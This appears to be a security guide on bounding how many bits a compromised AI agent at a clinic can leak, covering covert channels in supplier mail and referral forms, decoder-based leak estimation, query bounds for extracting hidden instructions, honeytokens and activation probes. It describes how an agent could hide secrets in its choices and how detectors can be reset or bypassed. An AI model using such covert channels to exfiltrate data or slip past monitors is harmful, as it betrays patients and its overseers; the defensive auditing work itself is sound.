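Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for two parties who distrust each other, such as a data centre's operator and an outside inspector, that doesn't require both to trust any single processor. The gateway overwrites free fields in network messages with random values. To produce these values, each party's device commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two numbers, so neither party can steer the result. Passive optical splitters on the cables let each party check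 that the gateway uses the agreed values. The design has not yet been built. The clinic could adopt the cheaper half of it by having two devices from different makers jointly supply the gateway's seeds.

None of this helps if the agent's software and every device on the way out are subverted and work together. An unchecked letter can then carry its full 5,200 bits again, and the attacker can learn everything the agent has read.

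## Checking a claimed bound

A vendor may tell the clinic that its agent leaks at most 40 bits of a key. An auditor can check such a claim in seven steps:

1. List the secrets and how hard each one is to guess.
2. List every route by which information can leave the agent.
3. Confirm that each route passes through a checkpoint the agent cannot alter.
4. Name the trusted parts and what an attacker gains by taking over each one.
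5. Compute the bound by counting the agent's choices on every route.
6. Try to break the bound.
7. Write the claim down with its assumptions.

Suppose the clinic chooses this design. The agent and an open model run in a protected machine on the rented server, on a graphics processor not shared with other customers. The gateway runs on a computer in the clinic's office. It holds the mail token and the patients' identity numbers, and gives the agent reference IDs instead of the numbers. Staff choose about ten patients a day, and the gateway opens one patient's record per session. It accepts supplier mail only from sessions that have opened no record. The runtime clears everything between sessions. The rented server, the approval service and the bookkeeper's device each hold a share of the signing key. The approval service and the bookkeeper's device help sign only payments that the bookkeeper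 has registered, up to $5,000 a day.

### Secrets, routes and trusted parts

For each secret, the auditor records the min-entropy remaining given what the attacker already knows. The clinic already has these figures for the signing key and the identity numbers, and the mail token has 128 bits if the provider generates 128 random bits. The auditor marks each diagnosis as a fact that any leak may expose. The list should also cover copies, such as old keys in backups and identity numbers a doctor typed into a free-text note.

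Vendors and evaluators have had guidance on listing the routes out since at least 1993, when the US National Computer Security Center published *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*. The task is also in the US government's current catalogue of controls, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Under control SC-31, an organisation identifies possible covert channels and estimates their maximum bandwidth. According to Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*, optional additions cover testing which channels an attacker could exploit and reducing their bandwidth to a chosen value. But CSF Tools' *SC-31* shows the control in none of the low, moderate and high baselines, so an ordinary audit against those baselines will not include it unless the clinic asks for it.

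The auditor tests whether a route passes through the checkpoint by trying to bypass it from inside the agent's machine, on the system the clinic actually uses. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a test network for attacking agents, and the local version passed all 60 of its isolation and enforcement checks. But in related tests on Google's cloud, Docker's network settings did not reliably stop a monitoring program from reaching the outside, and the program could still look up public domain names, through which a secret could leak.

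The clinic trusts the gateway, the two co-signers, the staff who register payments and choose patients, and the hosting company's firewall, which should let the agent's machine reach only the gateway. The firewall gives no protection against the hosting company itself, so there the clinic relies on the processor's maker instead. An attacker who takes over the gateway gets the mail token and all 500 identity numbers, while one who takes over a single co-signer gets a share that reveals nothing about the key. The auditor should therefore spend the most time on the gateway.

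### Counting the choices

| Route out | What the agent can choose | Who sees it | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail to suppliers | One of 16 texts or silence, in 40 slots a day | The supplier who receives it | 163 bits a day |
| Referral form | 1,024 codes, four urgency levels, eight departments | The hospital | 15 bits a form |
| Payments | Whether to submit a registered payment | The supplier who is owed it | 1 bit a payment |
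| Signatures | Which of up to 16 attempts to complete | The bank | About 4 bits a payment |
| Traffic to the gateway | Timing and volume | The hosting company | No known limit |

The figure for supplier mail depends on whose mail the attacker can see. If the agent also chooses among 50 suppliers, a single supplier still sees only 17 possibilities in each slot. Two suppliers who share what they receive see 33, which raises the daily limit to 202 bits. The clinic's mail provider sees every message and its recipient, and so sees 801 possibilities per slot, or 386 bits a day. A claim of "163 bits a day" is therefore wrong unless it is limited to an attacker who sees only one supplier's mail.

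For each secret, the auditor then takes the smaller of the amount that can leave and the amount the agent has read. A compromised runtime that remembers diagnoses between sessions could send 163 a day to a supplier, but the gateway lets it read only about ten a day. The runtime can use the remaining capacity to send other facts from the same records.

### Estimating a leak by attacking it

The count is an upper limit on the leak, so an attack that extracts more than the count allows proves that the auditor missed something. An attack that extracts less gives a lower bound on the leak.

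One way to attack is to build the attacker's tools, as Metere did to test his checkpoint. In each trial, the decoder gets whatever the checkpoint lets through, or an empty message if the checkpoint blocks the original. Metere estimates the mutual information I(X;Y) from the pairs of hidden bit X and recovered bit Y.

A common shortcut uses the decoder's accuracy a and reports 1 − H(a), where H is the entropy of a single bit. Metere points out that this can never show a closed channel as closed. A decoder that only guesses will rarely be right exactly half the time, and any deviation in either direction counts as a leak. The direct estimate of I(X;Y) also comes out too high on a finite sample, so he applies the Miller-Madow correction, which subtracts

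(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

for a table with r possible inputs, c possible outputs and N samples, and he counts any negative result as zero. Suppose a guessing decoder gets 516 of 1,000 bits right, with errors spread evenly between zeros and ones. The uncorrected estimate is 0.0007 bits per hidden bit, and the correction subtracts almost exactly that amount.

As with the noisy timing channel, a leak can be serious even when mutual information is small. If a decoder is right 55% of the time, the mutual information is only 0.007 bits, but the min-capacity is 0.14 bits. If the agent sends the same diagnosis about 540 times, the receiver can read it with 99% confidence. The auditor should therefore compute min-capacity from the same table and check how many times the agent could repeat a message.

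Metere recommends adding encoders that suit the organisation's own work. For the clinic, these would hide a diagnosis in the choice of department on a referral form or in the choice between two harmless texts.

When nobody knows how the secret affects the output, as with timing, the auditor can train a classifier instead. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) runs a system on chosen secrets and trains a classifier to guess the secret from the output. The classifier's success rate gives an estimate of the min-entropy leakage. If there are 100 equally likely secrets and the classifier guesses the right one 12% of the time, at least 3.6 bits leak.

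Given unlimited examples, some kinds of classifier are certain to approach the accuracy of the best possible attacker. One of these, the nearest-neighbour classifier, guesses the secret that produced the most similar earlier output. In a simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, where similar outputs tended to come from the same secret, it needed 333 examples to come close. Counting how often each output occurred with each secret needed 35,016. When the researchers assigned outputs at random, both methods needed 10,070. Cherubin and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee its accuracy after a fixed number of examples, and they recommend running several. If a classifier finds no leak, it may need more data.

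For a language model, the auditor should train the decoder on the model under audit, as Fairoze and colleagues did. They report both success rates and the uncertainty their decoders left, measured from the probability that the decoder gave to each correct digit. A two-digit secret starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty. Their best decoders recovered every test number from Claude Opus 4.6 but still left 2.06 bits by this measure. The measure can only overstate the remaining uncertainty, because it includes the decoder's own excess caution. An auditor who reported "4.6 of 6.6 bits leaked" would therefore understate the leak, so the report should also include the success rate. The researchers saw only the models' text, and an attacker who also sees the probabilities of each word could do better.

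### How many queries an attacker needs

A leak rate per reply can be turned into a minimum number of replies. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose that an attacker who accepts a failure rate of ε needs at least

N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the mutual information between one reply and the thing the attacker wants to know. They attacked seven models in three ways: extracting hidden instructions, getting forbidden answers and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. For attacks that adapted to each reply, the number of queries rose in almost exact inverse proportion to I. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Seeing the words' probabilities as well cut this to about a hundred, and seeing the model's full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. The clinic's gateway should therefore never pass on either one.

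As a guarantee, the simple formula fails in easy cases. A truthful yes-or-no reply leaks one bit and settles an even-odds diagnosis in one query, but for a 1% failure rate the formula demands seven. For a secret with K equally likely values, the paper also gives a form based on Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the chance of error to the information received:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) · log2 K − 1) / I

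For an identity number and a 1% failure rate, the numerator of Fano's bound is 28.6 bits. At 4 bits a message, the attacker needs at least eight messages, which agrees with the result from counting choices. For a yes-or-no diagnosis the numerator is negative, so this form of the bound guarantees nothing. The two-valued version of Fano's inequality shows that an attacker needs at least (1 − H(ε)) / I readings to learn an even-odds diagnosis, where I is the number of bits each reading leaks. For a timing channel that leaks 0.19 bits per reading, that is at least five readings.

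Even the better form covers only attackers who want to be nearly certain. The formula sets no minimum number of replies for an attacker content with a 1% chance of guessing the identity number, and by the 2^k bound six 4-bit messages may be enough. The guarantee also needs the largest I that any query can produce, but an auditor can measure only the queries they tried. Kaneko and Baldwin estimate I with methods that approach it from below, and dividing by too small an I gives too large a minimum. If the auditor measures 0.1 bits per reply, the clinic may believe that an identity number is safe for 286 replies. If a better decoder would have found 0.5 bits, the minimum is 58.

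### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the auditor tries one attack 300 times and nothing leaks. If the attack works with probability p, the chance of no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so the 95% upper limit on p after 300 trials without a leak is about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the 3/n rule to surgeons who have seen no complications in more than 30 cases.

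That is a weak assurance against someone who can keep trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. The auditor would need three million clean trials to lower the limit to one in a million. The limit also applies only to the attack and version the auditor tested. A library altered to misbehave only when it receives a 128-bit trigger would pass any feasible number of ordinary trials.

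Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, tested a defence that checks a model's word probabilities for signs that it is about to copy out a credential. The defence cut the share of 2,000 tasks that leaked a secret from 71.2% to zero. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the leak rate at 0.15% for tasks like those in the benchmark. But the study counts a leak only if the final output contains the secret itself. It would miss an agent that spells out a key in exclamation marks, so the clinic can infer little from this result about an attacker who encodes secrets.

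Pandey and colleagues prove that observing messages alone cannot certify how much private information they carry. A guarantee has to come from counting the agent's possible choices and from the checkpoint that enforces that count. Tests can find mistakes in both.

### Honeytokens and activation probes

Detection can reduce the number of days an agent leaks secrets, but not how much it can leak per day. A honeytoken, or canary, is a fake credential that no legitimate program should use, so any attempt to use it raises an alarm.

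Ghifiardi tested honeytokens against attacking agents that ran on small models. In an early run, the agent ignored every decoy, read a real key that a faulty page exposed, and exported the protected records after six calls. He then ran 20 sessions on each of three versions of the system. With the faulty page in place, the agent exported the records in all 20 sessions. It exported them in none when he removed the page, and in none when he replaced the real key with a fake one. The fake key also let the system identify the attacker and cut off its access in 19 of 20 sessions. All the measurable prevention came from removing the fault, and zero exports in 20 sessions still leaves an upper limit of 16.1% on the export rate.

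In a later test with several agents at once, the system cut off the attackers who used the fake key between 39 and 59 seconds after serving it, whereas METR's attacker had three weeks. However, in another run a legitimate agent that already held the right key picked up the fake one, used it and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore suggests short, reversible penalties, and his system blocked a client for 15 minutes.

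Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give the odds of catching a thief who picks one credential at random. With m real credentials, k honeytokens and a probability β that the detector misses a stolen honeytoken, the chance is

k / (m + k) · (1 − β)

With one real key, nine fakes and a 1% miss rate, the chance of detecting an attacker who tries one key at random is 89%. It drops towards zero if the attacker can tell which key belongs to a working tool. The clinic's gateway improves the chance of detection because the agent never sees a real credential. Any key the agent tries is therefore a fake, but an attacker who knows this will not try one.

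An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state before the model writes its reply. Chauhan and Revankar trained probes to recognise when a model was about to reveal a credential. On one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe kept working when the attacker asked for the secret in an encoded form, with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless prompts. It caught 88% of a wider mixture of attacks. The method needs access to the model's internals, which companies selling model access rarely give. It also doesn't cover credentials that an agent puts into a tool call, and it assumes an honest runtime.

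Chauhan and Revankar also built a running leakage score for whole conversations. It caught 45 of 50 synthetic conversations in which an attacker drew out a secret little by little, while detectors that judged each reply separately caught at most six. They state that the score is not a certified upper bound. It cannot exceed about 4.1 bits for one reply, even if that reply contains a whole 256-bit key, and an attacker can reset it by starting a new conversation. A builder who used it as the leakage budget could underestimate the leakage by a factor of 60.

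### Writing the claim

A usable claim names the attacker, the secret, the period, the maximum number of bits and the conditions. For the clinic, one such claim is: "An attacker who controls the runtime and sees one supplier's mail receives at most 163 bits a day through that mail. This assumes that the gateway's code is correct, that the agent's machine can reach only the gateway, and that the attacker does not also control the host." The auditor adds the software versions, the attacks tried, the number of trials and the upper limit those trials support.

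The claim is no longer justified once one of its conditions changes. A new tool may create a new route for leaks, a new model requires a newly trained decoder, and a published attack on the processor immediately invalidates an assumption.

The table applies the procedure to the clinic's design. A bound of 0 bits means that nothing the attacker sees depends on the secret, as long as the assumption listed beside it holds. The bound for the signing key also assumes that the attacker has limited computing power.

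| Attacker | Secret | What the attacker learns | Bound | Assumption | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of text the agent reads | Signing key | Nothing | 0 bits | No machine holds the whole key | The bookkeeper registers a false invoice |
| | Mail token | Nothing | 0 bits | The gateway removes the token from every reply | The agent sends unwanted fixed texts, up to 40 a day |
| | Identity number | Nothing | 0 bits | The gateway recognises every number in a record | A number in a free-text note reaches the agent |
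| | Diagnosis | Nothing through supplier mail | 0 bits | The runtime carries nothing between sessions | An accomplice at the hospital receives 15 chosen bits a form |
| Supplier of a tool or skill | Signing key | One share | 0 bits | The attacker has no second share | The tool blocks or delays payments |
| | Mail token | Nothing | 0 bits | The tool cannot run on the gateway | Unwanted fixed texts |
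| | Identity number | Nothing | 0 bits | As for the author of text | The tool puts one patient's number on another's form |
| | Diagnosis | Diagnoses in the records the agent opens | About ten patients a day | The gateway opens only the records staff choose | The tool returns with every restart until someone removes it |
| Controller of the runtime | Signing key | One share | 0 bits | The co-signers check registrations themselves | If they stop checking, up to $5,000 a day |
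| | Mail token | Nothing | 0 bits | The gateway runs on a separate machine | The attacker picks the texts while access lasts |
| | Identity number | Nothing | 0 bits | The gateway refuses comparisons with numbers the agent supplies | If it allows them, 30 questions reveal a number |
| | Diagnosis | Diagnoses in the records the agent opens | About ten patients a day, and 163 bits a day to one supplier | The firewall lets the agent reach only the gateway | One forgotten route removes the 163-bit limit |
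| Operator of the host | Signing key | One share | 0 bits | The other signers run elsewhere | The operator shuts the agent down |
| | Mail token | Nothing | 0 bits | The token never reaches the rented server | A burglary or break-in at the office |
| | Identity number | Nothing | 0 bits | Only reference IDs reach the rented server | A number in a free-text note, if the TEE fails |
| | Diagnosis | Timing and volume of encrypted traffic | None proven | The TEE withstands this operator | A broken TEE, or an agent that signals to the host, exposes about ten patients a day |
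| Supplier of altered code or an altered model | Signing key | At most one share | 0 bits | The signers run software from different suppliers | The same altered library in two signers reveals the key |
| | Mail token | Nothing, unless the gateway's code is altered | 0 bits, or the whole token | Someone independent reviewed the gateway's code | Mail in the clinic's name until the clinic notices |
| | Identity number | Nothing, unless the gateway's code is altered | 0 bits, or all 500 numbers | As for the mail token | The clinic cannot replace the numbers |
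| | Diagnosis | Whatever the altered part has read | 15 bits a form for an altered model; as for the controller of the runtime if the runtime is altered | The gateway is honest | Attestation and tests both pass, and the leak lasts for years |
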